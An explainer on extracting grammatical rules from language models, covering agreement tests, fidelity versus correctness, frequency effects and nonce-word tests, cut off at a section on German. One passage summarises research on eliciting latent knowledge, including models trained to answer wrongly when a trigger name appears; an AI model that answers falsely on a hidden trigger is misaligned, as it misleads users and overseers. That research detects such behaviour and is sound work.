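# Extracting explicit grammatical rules from language models

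## What it means to extract a grammatical rule from a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model of English gives "are" a higher probability than "is", though nobody wrote a rule of grammar into it. Extracting a grammatical rule means stating such a regularity explicitly, in words, logic or code, so that a person can read it and apply it to new sentences. This interests linguists because models learn grammar from text alone, which bears on an old dispute about how much grammar a child must be born with.

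Language models work with tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, which splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Nearly every current model is a transformer, a type of neural network that turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous ones. The activations vary with the input, while the parameters, which determine what each layer computes, stay fixed after training. The layers contain attention heads (9,216 in GPT-3), which weight the earlier tokens and mix information from them into the current position. A head can therefore bring information about a subject to the position where the verb is due, even when many words separate the two.

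Training starts from a network that predicts no better than chance. The training procedure gives it a passage, compares its prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error in that context. If the passage is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the adjustment makes "are" more likely after "The keys to the cabinet". Because the network uses the same parameters for every sentence, its predictions also shift for others, such as those beginning "The letters to the minister". Parameters that track whether subjects are singular or plural reduce the error on a vast number of sentences at once, which is roughly why regular behaviour can emerge without any stated rule. But the procedure measures only the error, so a collection of shallow patterns that yields the same predictions does equally well. Millière warns that such pattern matching could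 in principle account for much fluent grammar.

Older programs had explicit grammatical rules that did not need to be extracted. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote around 1971, parsed English commands using rules that a programmer had typed in, so anyone with the source code and enough skill could look them up. A neural network has no such list. Budding (2025) points out in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that its individual parameters generally do not correspond one-to-one to rules.

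### The agreement rule and its rival

Most English nouns form the plural by adding -s or -es ("key", "keys"; "box", "boxes"), but a minority have forms that learners must pick up one at a time, such as "children" and "feet". In most varieties of English, a subject and its verb must share their number (Arehalli and Linzen, 2024), as in "the dog runs" and "the dogs run". This requirement is called number agreement. The ending -s marks the plural on the noun but the singular on the verb.

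Subjects often contain more than one noun, so the agreement rule has to specify which one the verb agrees with. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, state that the form of a third-person present-tense verb depends on the head of its subject, which is the noun that the rest of the phrase describes. In "the keys to the cabinet", the head is "keys", and "to the cabinet" specifies which keys. Applying the rule means finding the verb's subject, finding the head within it, and matching the verb to the head's number. This requires some grasp of how the words group into phrases, which a string of words doesn't mark.

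A much simpler rule is to match the verb to the nearest noun on its left. Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, calls this the linear heuristic and the subject rule the hierarchical one. Four sentence openings show where the two rules give different verb forms.

| Opening | Agree with the head noun | Agree with the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is |
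| The key to the cabinets | is | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are |

The rules predict different verb forms only when "key" and "cabinet" differ in number. The noun next to the verb is then an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number. When both nouns are singular or both are plural, a correct verb doesn't show which rule produced it.

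Everyday text consists mostly of such uninformative cases. Linzen and colleagues trained a small network of an older type on only the nouns before each verb in Wikipedia sentences. It still chose correctly between singular and plural verbs about 95% of the time. But when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, a version that received only common nouns was wrong in 46.4% of cases, close to chance. A model can therefore be highly accurate on ordinary prose even if it is very poor at identifying subjects, so the behavioural tests use minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one feature, such as "is" or "are" after an attractor.

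The distance between a subject's head noun and its verb has no fixed limit. In Ginn's example, "The men that work on the bridge that the city owns are chatting", nine words separate "men" from "are", and the noun nearest the verb, "city", would take "is".

The four cabinet openings don't rule out every rival rule. "Agree with the first noun in the sentence" gives the right verb in all four, but it fails on a different construction such as "The cabinet's keys are", where the first noun is singular and the head is plural. Budding illustrates the general difficulty with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. The network's answers might fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears as well as they fit one about slitted and round pupils, until someone tests it on a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils. A finite set of sentences can eliminate particular rivals, but there will always be some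 rule that nobody thought to test.

### Three activities under one name

Researchers use the word "extraction" for at least three different activities, which need different evidence.

A researcher may try to read the rule from the network's internals by looking for the subject's number in the activations, then altering those activations to see whether the verb changes. The aim is to explain where the network registers that "keys" is plural and how that information reaches the position before the verb. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) identifies the units that respond most strongly to each of 67 English syntactic phenomena in seven models whose parameters are public. It reports that these units play a causal part in the models' behaviour, but still describes the way models represent grammar as an open question. This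 is understandable, because a list of units gives only their location, and a rule would also have to state what the network computes there.

To describe what extraction might uncover, Budding borrows a distinction that the philosopher Martin Davies made in 1990 between three ways a system can relate to a rule. The system may hold the rule explicitly, as an entry that it retrieves and uses. It may merely conform to the rule, in that its outputs fit it. Or it may have tacit knowledge of the rule, which means that it contains no written rule but has an internal structure that the rule correctly describes and that causes the behaviour. Davies doubted that neural networks could meet the conditions for tacit knowledge, but Budding argues that transformers can. The word "knowledge" is controversial here, since a system might satisfy Davies's conditions without having any concept of a subject or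 a verb. Budding also raises a possibility that is more worrying for extraction, which is that the structures that drive the behaviour might have no description in human terms, even in principle. A researcher could then locate the mechanism and still have no rule to write down.

One can also fit a symbolic description to a network without examining its internals. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, did this with an algorithm named TREPAN. It queries a trained network and uses the outputs to build a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. For subject-verb agreement, one would give a model thousands of sentence openings, record whether "is" or "are" was more probable after each, and search for a short rule that reproduces the results. The rule is readable by design, but it may not describe anything inside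 the network, because two networks can give identical answers by different means.

The remaining option is to ask the model for the rule. A user can type "When does English use 'are' and when 'is'?" and get a rule in plain words within seconds. But the computation that produces this answer may have little in common with the computation that puts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

### Fidelity and correctness

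A rule that someone has extracted can be right about the language, or right about the model, and these come apart whenever the model makes mistakes. Take a set of *n* sentence openings. For each opening, note the verb form that the rule prescribes, the form to which the model gives the higher probability, and the form that English grammar requires. Then:

fidelity = (openings where the rule's form is the model's form) / *n*

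correctness = (openings where the rule's form is the grammatical form) / *n*

Work on neural networks has long distinguished a rule's fidelity to the network from its accuracy. Craven and Shavlik reported the two separately for their trees. *Understanding the data*, an overview of rule extraction, lists both as criteria for a good extracted rule, along with comprehensibility and consistency.

The two measures can rank rules differently. Suppose a model completes 100 openings and chooses the wrong verb in 8 of them, always after a plural subject with a singular attractor. Rule A is the textbook rule, "agree with the head noun". Rule B adds an exception to Rule A, which is to use the singular when the subject is plural and a singular noun stands directly before the verb, at least five words after the head. The exception applies to 6 of the 100 openings, and all 6 are among the model's 8 mistakes.

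| Rule (invented figures) | Correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| A: the textbook rule | 100 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| B: the messier rule | 94 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

Rule A is the better choice for teaching English, but Rule B is better for predicting what this model will write next, even though it is wrong about English.

The textbook rule is always correct, so it agrees with the model exactly where the model is correct, and its fidelity of 92 is simply the model's accuracy. If a later model made only one mistake, the rule's fidelity would rise to 99, but we would have learned nothing about how the model chooses verbs. Fidelity also depends on which sentences are tested, so a claim of high fidelity means little without a description of them. If none of the hundred openings had contained attractors, Rule A, Rule B and the nearest-noun rule would all have given the same answers and received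 the same score.

Some research suggests that models may follow something like Rule B. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) cites findings that models err more often when an attractor comes between the subject and verb, as in "the athletes near the bike know", and suggests that they may rely on specific patterns or surface cues rather than a general agreement rule. Chang and Bergen (2024), who surveyed over 250 studies of English language models, likewise describe many of the models' weaknesses as patterns from text applied too broadly or too narrowly. But such mistakes don't prove that a model lacks a general rule. People make them too, and few would conclude that someone who hurriedly writes "the keys to the cabinet is" has no rule of agreement. The 8 mistakes in the invented example might come from a collection of separate habits, or from a general rule that a nearby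 noun sometimes interferes with. Rule B's 98 is consistent with both explanations, so distinguishing them requires evidence from inside the network.

### Why reciting the textbook rule proves little

A current model asked for the rule will very likely state Rule A. Its training text includes grammar books, style guides and school worksheets, so a sentence such as "the verb agrees with its subject" is a probable continuation of a question about verbs. A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun could have learned to produce the same sentence. Because the answer is about equally likely whether or not the model follows Rule A, it is little evidence that the model does. The stated rule is correct, but its fidelity is unknown until someone compares it with the model's choices.

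Grammar books also contain advice that good writers ignore, such as the ban on ending a sentence with a preposition, and a model can reproduce that advice too. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes the broader point that people often write false things, so the most likely continuation of a text is not necessarily true.

*Explain-then-Process* (2025) gives some direct evidence that large models can explain grammatical rules yet often fail to apply them when judging sentences. A large model first wrote a short explanation of the relevant rule. The researchers then gave this explanation to a target model, which had to choose the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair. Accuracy rose across English, Chinese and Russian test sets, and the explanation alone cut the average gap between small and large models by 20%. If the rule had already governed a model's choices, supplying the explanation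 should have changed little. This inference is weaker for the small models, because their explanations came from a larger model and may have added information those models lacked. The tests also measured judgements in reply to a prompt, which may differ from the probabilities a model assigns when it continues a text.

Whether a model applies a grammatical rule can depend on the task. In Ancient Greek, an acute accent on the last vowel of a word normally becomes grave when another word follows. Filan (2026), in *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a fill-in-the-blank exercise from a textbook, and it adjusted some accents and missed others. When he had it translate the same passage from English back into Greek, every accent was right. He invited readers to get the correct answers out of the model without using any knowledge of Greek.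 He received a little over 20 entries, and none of those that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Its successor, Opus 4.7, solved the exercise in one attempt with extended reasoning switched on. This is one person's account of one exercise, but it suggests that a fidelity score should be reported with the task as well as the sentences, because a rule that predicts a model's translations may not predict its answers to an exercise.

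A model's statement of a rule would be stronger evidence if it departed from the textbook where the model's behaviour does. If a model that makes the mistakes that Rule B's exception describes also stated that exception, the statement would be very unlikely to have come from a grammar book.

Extracting grammatical rules interests researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, because they face the same problem in cases where nobody can check the answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Some plans would fool the camera, and the AI would have to take account of the trick to predict the picture, even though the picture would look fine to a person. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system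 to report such facts. In training, a "reporter" that translates what the predictor has worked out can give the same answers as one that says what a human would believe on seeing the video, because the two differ only where humans are fooled. A recited textbook rule resembles the second reporter's answer, since a grammarian would give that rule whatever the model does. Experiments need cases with a known answer, and researchers sometimes build them. Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Small classifiers that read the models' activations could still recover much of the truth. On a standard measure of how well a score separates true from false, the best method closed 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings. English agreement already has known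 answers. Any fluent reader can see that "The keys to the cabinet is" is wrong, and anyone with access to a model's probabilities can check which verb it gives the higher probability.

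## Tests of behaviour: when models follow number agreement and when they fail

The usual test of agreement needs nothing but a model's output. A researcher gives the model an opening such as "The keys to the cabinet", reads off the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, and checks which is higher. Suppose "are" gets 0.06 and "is" gets 0.02, with the rest spread over other words. Researchers usually work with logarithms, because the probabilities of longer strings become inconveniently small:

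log P(are | The keys to the cabinet) − log P(is | The keys to the cabinet) = −2.81 − (−3.91) = 1.10

The difference is positive, so the model passes this item. If the model splits a verb such as "admires" into two tokens, the researcher adds their log probabilities. Accuracy is the share of openings, out of hundreds or thousands, that the model passes, and random guessing would score about 50%. The size of the difference doesn't affect accuracy, so a model that gives "are" a slightly higher probability than "is" gets as much credit as one that gives "is" almost no probability.

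Comparing the probability of a single word works only when that word alone makes the difference and everything relevant comes before it. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not, but the problem is the combination of "most" and "ever". Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, therefore compared whole sentences, adding up the log probability of each word given the words before it. In an agreement pair only the verb differs, so the two methods are very similar, although the whole-sentence method also counts the words after the verb.

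### What the probability of a sentence measures

A sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to grammar, such as a rare name or an odd subject matter. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate the two influences. In their account a writer starts with a message *m* and either puts it into words grammatically (*g* = 1) or makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* is then a sum over all the ways it could have come about:

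P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) · P(*g* | *m*) · P(*m*)

They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording and that errors are rare, with a small probability ε. For a grammatical sentence *s*, nearly all the probability then comes from its own message. A version *s′* with one error costs an extra factor of ε, plus a roughly constant term *c* for the number of possible errors and the other messages nearby:

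log P(*s*) ≈ log P(*m*)

log P(*s′*) ≈ log P(*m*) + log ε + *c*

Subtracting the second line from the first removes log P(*m*). The difference depends only on the error, so researchers compare sentences in pairs.

The meaning of the sentences can still decide the result if the pair is badly chosen. Hu and colleagues built eight strings from "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Those two strings differ in the noun, whereas agreement tests keep the noun and change the verb, so an unlikely subject lowers the probability of both versions equally.

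The account fitted most of Hu and colleagues' results on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the difference between them tended to be larger where people saw a larger difference in acceptability. When the researchers pooled the English sentences and ignored the pairing, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even with corrections for length and word frequency. The same models got about 80% of the pairs right.

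Critics including Evelina Leivada have objected that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to a minimally different one. They argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But no such threshold can exist for a language model, because there are infinitely many grammatical sentences and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. Infinitely many of them must therefore be less probable than any given ungrammatical string whose probability is above zero. This answers the argument about a threshold, but it doesn't explain how people judge a sentence without a comparison.

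The subtraction does not cancel the effect of how often each verb form occurs. The derivation assumes that the penalty for an error is about the same everywhere, but some verbs are much more common in one form than in the other, so a model may choose the right form simply because it is the more common one.

### From recurrent networks to BERT

The first large test used recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and keep a running summary of what they have read. Linzen and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, an LSTM, to predict whether the upcoming verb would be singular or plural, and it was wrong in only 0.83% of Wikipedia sentences. A similar network trained just to predict the next word was wrong in 6.78%.

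Most of the mistakes came after attractors, which are nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number. Psychologists call these mistakes attraction errors. Even the network with explicit number training was wrong in 6.5% of cases when the last noun between a singular subject and its verb was plural, and in 17.6% when there were four attractors. A Google language model with about a billion parameters, one of the best of its day, failed 28.5% of the time after a single attractor. Small grammatical words also mattered. With one attractor, the number-trained network was wrong in 3.2% of sentences without a relative clause and 9.9% of those with one, such as "The landmarks that this article lists here are". When the writer had left out "that", the error rate was 25%.

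Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone was not enough to learn agreement. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion about two years later in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained a more carefully tuned LSTM only to predict words, and on the same test sentences it did almost as well as the network trained on number.

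They also worried that models might get agreement right through meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. So they replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical form, producing strings such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The correct verb form is still "finds", but meaning no longer helps the model choose it. English accuracy fell from 81.0% on the original sentences to 74.1% on the nonsense ones. These figures are rough because they rest on only 41 original sentences. In the nonsense sentences, neither verb form was ever the model's most probable next word, so the test measured a preference between two unlikely continuations.

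Marvin and Linzen (2018) generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates, which let them compare constructions under controlled conditions. They tested an LSTM and people recruited online. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) ran most of the same pairs through BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT predicts a masked word from the words on both sides, so Goldberg gave it the whole sentence with the verb masked.

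| Construction | Example | LSTM | People | BERT (smaller version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The author laughs | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| Second clause | The bankers knew the officer smiles | 99% | 93% | 83% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles | 57% | 85% | 85% |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 50% | 85% | 89% |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 84% | 78% | 95% |

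"The keys to the cabinet are" belongs in the third row, where the LSTM did little better than guessing. The last two rows test two verbs from the same sentence, "swims" and "love". The LSTM beat people on "love", whose subject is right beside it, and did much worse on "swims". Marvin and Linzen suggest that nearby nouns interfere most in these networks, whereas people are more likely to confuse one subject with another.

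The LSTM made little use of the subject in the fourth row, as a breakdown by whether each noun is singular or plural shows. The last column follows from the accuracies, since a wrong answer after a plural subject is a singular verb.

| Opening | Correct verb | LSTM accuracy | Singular verb chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author that the minister likes | laughs | 83% | 83% |
| The author that the ministers like | laughs | 51% | 51% |
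| The authors that the minister likes | laugh | 18% | 82% |
| The authors that the ministers like | laugh | 50% | 50% |

Changing "author" to "authors" had almost no effect on the LSTM's choice of verb. Changing "minister" to "ministers" cut the share of singular verbs by about 32 percentage points. In this construction, the model therefore leans towards singular verbs unless the noun in the relative clause is plural. This description is useless as a rule of English, but it predicts the LSTM's mistakes far better than the textbook rule does.

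BERT was much more accurate on natural sentences than on nonsense ones. Goldberg found it 96% to 97% accurate on Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, whether there was one attractor or four. On Gulordava and colleagues' nonsense sentences, the smaller version of BERT scored 83% and the larger 80%. Goldberg warns against comparing these scores directly with those of earlier models, because BERT had more training text and could see the words after the verb, and because he had to drop verbs that were missing from its vocabulary.

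Later models are even better at ordinary agreement, but they still made errors on harder sentences. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* cites work by Lampinen (2024) in which Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model, often failed at more difficult grammatical tasks. Hu and colleagues' 80% figure covers many kinds of grammatical contrast and includes Llama-3-70B, which Meta released in 2024. These models are old by 2026 standards, so their error rates may not reflect those of current systems.

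### Verbs that are much commoner in one form

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model has learned a general rule or memorized which subjects go with which verbs. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what was in the training data. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained their own copies of BERT on Wikipedia, so they could count every word and change how often it appeared.

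They considered three kinds of learner. An ideal rule-follower would correctly classify every noun and verb as singular or plural and always match them. A memoriser would store which words occur together, without any categories for "singular" or "plural". A noisy rule-follower would apply the right rule but sometimes misclassify a word.

Subject-verb pairs that never occurred together in training distinguish the memoriser from the other two, because a lookup table of pairs has no entry for them and would perform at chance, with 50% errors. On natural sentences, BERT's error rate was 3.3% for pairs it had seen in training and 8.8% for unseen pairs. The researchers also combined 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames into more than seven million nonsense sentences, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect". On these, the error rates were 15.6% for seen pairs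 and 17.6% for unseen ones. Both error rates for unseen pairs are far below the 50% expected from a memoriser. BERT had seen all the individual words in training, so the test covers only new combinations of familiar words.

Unlike an ideal rule-follower, BERT was affected by how common each verb form was. In the nonsense sentences, it was wrong only 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, but 62.5% of the time when the reverse was true. "Combat", for example, occurs 102 times as often in the training text as "combats", partly because it is also a noun.

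Common verb forms differ from rare ones in more than frequency, so Wei and colleagues isolated the effect of frequency by retraining BERT. They chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence that contained them from the training data, and put back controlled numbers of examples. In one series, each verb appeared equally often in the singular and the plural, between 1 and 10,000 times per form. BERT made fewer errors on verbs with more examples. In another series, they held the correct form at 100 or 1,000 examples and varied the number of examples of the competing form. Errors increased as the competing form became more common. Because only the counts changed, these experiments show that frequency affects how often BERT makes errors.

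To find out why, the researchers trained small classifiers (probes) on BERT's activations. One probe predicted the subject's number from the activations at the hidden verb's position, and another predicted the number of the verb form itself. For rare verbs, the probes' combined error rate was close to BERT's own. This fits the noisy rule-follower, which would match subject and verb correctly but had not yet learned whether a rare form was singular or plural. BERT needed roughly 10 to 100 examples to learn a form's number, although one informative sentence would be enough in principle.

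The same explanation doesn't work for verbs with one form much more common than the other. The probe identified the number of the correct form equally well however common the wrong form was, but BERT chose the wrong form more often as that form became more common. Wei and colleagues leave open whether BERT has the rule but frequency overrides it, or whether it has no rule in these cases.

A calculation shows how the first could happen without any failure to match subject and verb. A model that predicts words should combine its estimate of the subject's number with the frequency of each form:

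odds of singular form = [P(singular subject) × P(singular form | singular subject)] / [P(plural subject) × P(plural form | plural subject)]

Suppose the model assigns a 95% probability to the subject being singular, and the verb's plural form is 100 times as likely after a plural subject as its singular form is after a singular one. The odds of the singular form to the plural are (0.95 × 1) / (0.05 × 100) = 0.19, so a little doubt about the subject makes the wrong, plural form about five times as likely as the singular. If this is what happens, clearer evidence about the subject, such as "these" before the noun, should weaken the frequency effect.

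The models' behaviour rules out perfect rule-following and memorised pairs as explanations, but a collection of separate habits could still produce the same errors as one rule applied with noise. Success on unseen pairs means that the models very likely classify words as singular or plural in some general way, but it is weaker evidence that they use this classification in a single rule across every construction.

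### How the errors change during training

The order in which a model learns agreement gives some further evidence. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* followed models of between 14 million and 410 million parameters through training, with ten independently trained copies of each size. It tracked singular and plural subjects, with and without an attractor, separately.

At first the models almost always preferred "is" to "are", whatever the subject, because "is" is more frequent. For most other verbs they preferred the plural, since forms such as "admire" are more common than "admires". Early in training, at around steps 128 to 512, the models began to match the verb to the noun just before it. Accuracy rose sharply on sentences like "The athletes near the bikes are" and fell on sentences like "The athlete near the bikes is". Accuracy then improved on all types of sentence. Most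 of these changes were not visible in the average, because gains on some sentences offset losses on others.

In the first two stages, the model seems to rely on counts of single words and then of neighbouring pairs. Its later improvement might come from using ever longer word patterns or from learning something more general. The study is exploratory and leaves that question open, but it suggests that the frequency effects and attraction errors could come from an early reliance on simple word counts that later learning reduces but does not remove.

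### Other languages and unnatural ones

English was the hardest of the four languages that Gulordava and colleagues tested. It marks number sparingly, and they suspect that its endings give a model too little information, although the English test also contained only two constructions, both difficult. In the other three languages, their LSTM scored 92.1% (Italian), 94.7% (Hebrew) and 96.1% (Russian) on original sentences, and between 80.8% and 88.8% on nonsense sentences. Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5% on original sentences and 88.4% on nonsense, compared with 92.1% and 85.5% for the LSTM. Since people also do worse on nonsense, a model's drop in accuracy there is poor evidence that it lacks a rule.

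*Does BERT agree?* (2019) extended the tests to other kinds of agreement, such as agreement between adjectives and nouns. It covered 26 languages, according to *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests* (2020). BERT did well overall, but slightly worse as the distance and the number of distracting nouns increased. It therefore succeeds, and makes the same kinds of errors, in languages other than English.

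If these networks learn agreement because they are suited to human grammar, they should have difficulty learning a grammar that no human language has. In *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, Mitchell and Bowers (2020) retrained Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM on altered English. In one version, they put a marker at a random point in each sentence and reversed the words after it, so that "The man whose dog barks likes apples" became "The man whose dog [marker] apples likes barks". In another, they inserted a word repeated 23 times, and in a third, they replaced every word after the marker with an arbitrary substitute.

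| Training and test sentences | Accuracy on agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 79.3% |
| Reversed after the marker | 79.3% |
| Repeated word inserted | 73.2% |
| Words swapped after the marker | 75.6% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the standard errors were as large as 4.6 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The network seems to have no strong preference for humanlike structure. This is evidence against treating it as a model of how children learn, but not evidence that it failed to learn a rule for English, since a network that can learn many kinds of rule may still have learned this one.

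Mitchell and Bowers's second experiment tests the agreement rule more directly. For each sentence, they took the difference between the network's scores for the singular and the plural verb, and calculated how a small change in each parameter would alter it. This gives a list of numbers for each sentence. Two lists have a similarity near 1 if the sentences depend on the same parameters in the same way, and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. Sentences with the same opening but different verbs scored around 0.35, while entirely different sentences mostly scored close to 0. When one sentence needed a singular verb and the other a plural, the similarity was usually slightly positive, so training the network on the correct singular in one would tend to make the singular more likely in the other, where it would be wrong. Mitchell and Bowers conclude that the network has no unified concept of agreement.

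This is the best evidence here for separate habits, but the method measures only the effect of tiny changes. It also leaves out the parameters that represent individual words and those that turn the final activations into word scores, so it would miss any shared step in those parameters. The network was an LSTM, so the result may not carry over to transformers.

### What an extracted rule has to reproduce

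To achieve high fidelity to the models in these experiments, a rule would need more inputs than the number of the head noun, because it has to account for all of the following:

- The models usually choose the right verb, including for subjects and verbs that never occurred together in training. They also stay well above chance on many nonsense sentences, so a list of memorised pairs will not do.
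- They make more mistakes when a noun of the other number comes between subject and verb. The rule must say how much each attractor matters in a given model, since four attractors hardly affected BERT but badly misled the early LSTMs.
- The same model can succeed with one verb and fail with another after the same opening. The rule therefore has to take account of the verb, including how often each of its forms occurred in training.
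- Accuracy depends on the construction even when the numbers of the nouns stay the same. A rule fitted to "The keys to the cabinet are" has to be tested again on "The keys that the guard holds are".

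## Tests with invented words: rule or analogy

When BERT chose the right verb for a subject and verb that had never occurred together in training, both words had still appeared in training separately. A stricter test uses a word that the learner cannot have met. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a made-up creature with the sentence "This is a wug", then showed them two and asked them to finish "Now there are two ...". A child who had only memorised plurals would have no answer, so a child who says "wugs" must have some way of forming plurals that extends to new words. Linguists call such a pattern productive.

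"Wug" is no longer useful for testing a language model, because linguists have written about wugs for decades. Researchers therefore invent new words, called nonce words, and check that these don't appear in the training text when that text is public.

### What each account predicts

One explanation of "wugs" is that speakers have a symbolic rule that adds -s, and memorise exceptions such as "children". The rule covers anything that counts as a noun, however rare it is and whatever it sounds like. Speakers don't need to store "keys", because they can build it from "key".

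The rival explanation is that the speaker has no rule and works by analogy, comparing "wug" with stored words such as "bug" and "mug" and forming its plural the same way. The outcome depends on which words are similar and, in some versions, on how common they are. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the invented verb "spling". People often judge its past tense to be "splang", on the pattern of "sing" and "ring", even though far more English verbs take -ed.

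| Invented word | Rule with memorised exceptions | Analogy to similar words |
|---|---|---|
| wug | wugs | wugs, like "bugs" |
| sungus | sunguses | sunguses or sungi, like "fungi" |
| spling (past tense) | splinged | splinged or splang, like "sang" |

Both accounts give "wugs", so the classic answer shows that the speaker can go beyond a list but doesn't show how.

The dispute over neural networks began in 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland built one that turned English verbs into their past tenses without an explicit rule. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that its many failures would persist in any network without a symbolic component. Pinker and others later defended a mixed theory, in which a rule produces regular forms and analogy produces irregular ones. This theory is harder to test than one with only a rule, because it also allows irregular forms of invented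 verbs, such as "splang" for "spling".

### Plurals and other new forms in English

Language models coin words without being asked to. For *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 1,000 passages by 1,100 tokens each, then searched its training text, 7.7 billion words of web pages, for matches. GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. But it also produced words that were not in the training text, including "IKEA-ness" and the inflected form "Swissified", and its new words were usually well formed. Each new word, including any plural GPT-2 had never seen, works like an item in a wug test. This evidence is limited because the items come from the model's own output. If it seldom coins words whose form is doubtful, its coinages will look better than its answers to a fixed list of questions would.

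In *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023), Leonie Weissweiler and others tested ChatGPT-3.5 on a fixed list of invented words in English, German, Tamil and Turkish. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT never matched the best human annotator or the strongest specialised programs. It did best in German, even though German has a much more complicated plural system than English and supplies less of the training text.

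Pantelidou and colleagues then tested six newer and older models, along with 40 native speakers each of English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek, on 30 invented nouns per language. In each item, one invented thing, such as a "sottle", turns up in a garden and a second joins it a day later, and the person or model has to supply the plural. People scored 84.8% in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in Greek and 95.7% in Spanish. Mistral's model scored 100% in English and Spanish, and ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek and Grok 3 also scored 100% in Spanish. BERT failed almost completely, perhaps because it normally fills a blank with a single token from a fixed vocabulary, which rules out most invented plurals. Without BERT, the models and the people did not differ significantly overall.

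The models' lead in English is less impressive than it looks, partly because the researchers counted people's slips as errors, such as typing "computer" for "fomputer" or adding a stray "yes". More importantly, the test hardly distinguished using a rule from using an analogy. The researchers made each noun by changing the first consonant of a real one ("cucumber" became "mucumber"), so a model that copied the plural of the nearest real word would get nearly everything right. The most revealing item is "sungus". Some people and some models gave the plural "sungi", as analogy to "fungus" predicts, but the researchers scored it as a mistake.

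The models did worst in Catalan, and the number of speakers of a language predicted their accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. This result is weak because it covers only four languages, and it fits both the rule and the analogy accounts, since a learner needs examples either to acquire a rule or to build up a memory of known words. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues, 2025) found that large models struggle to combine word parts when the root is invented, and that their performance falls sharply as the words become more complex. High scores on adding one English -s may therefore not carry over to languages that add several endings to a word.

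Inventing a token instead of a spelling is one way to remove the resemblance to particular real words. English speakers say "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) finds that a model encodes this difference along a single direction in its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. The study's wug test uses artificial tokens that vary only along that direction. A model has no memorised article for such a token, so if its choice of article followed the direction, it would have to be using the sound. The model could still be using analogy, though, because moving a token toward the vowel end of the direction also moves it closer to every stored word that begins with a vowel.

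### German, where no plural ending has a majority

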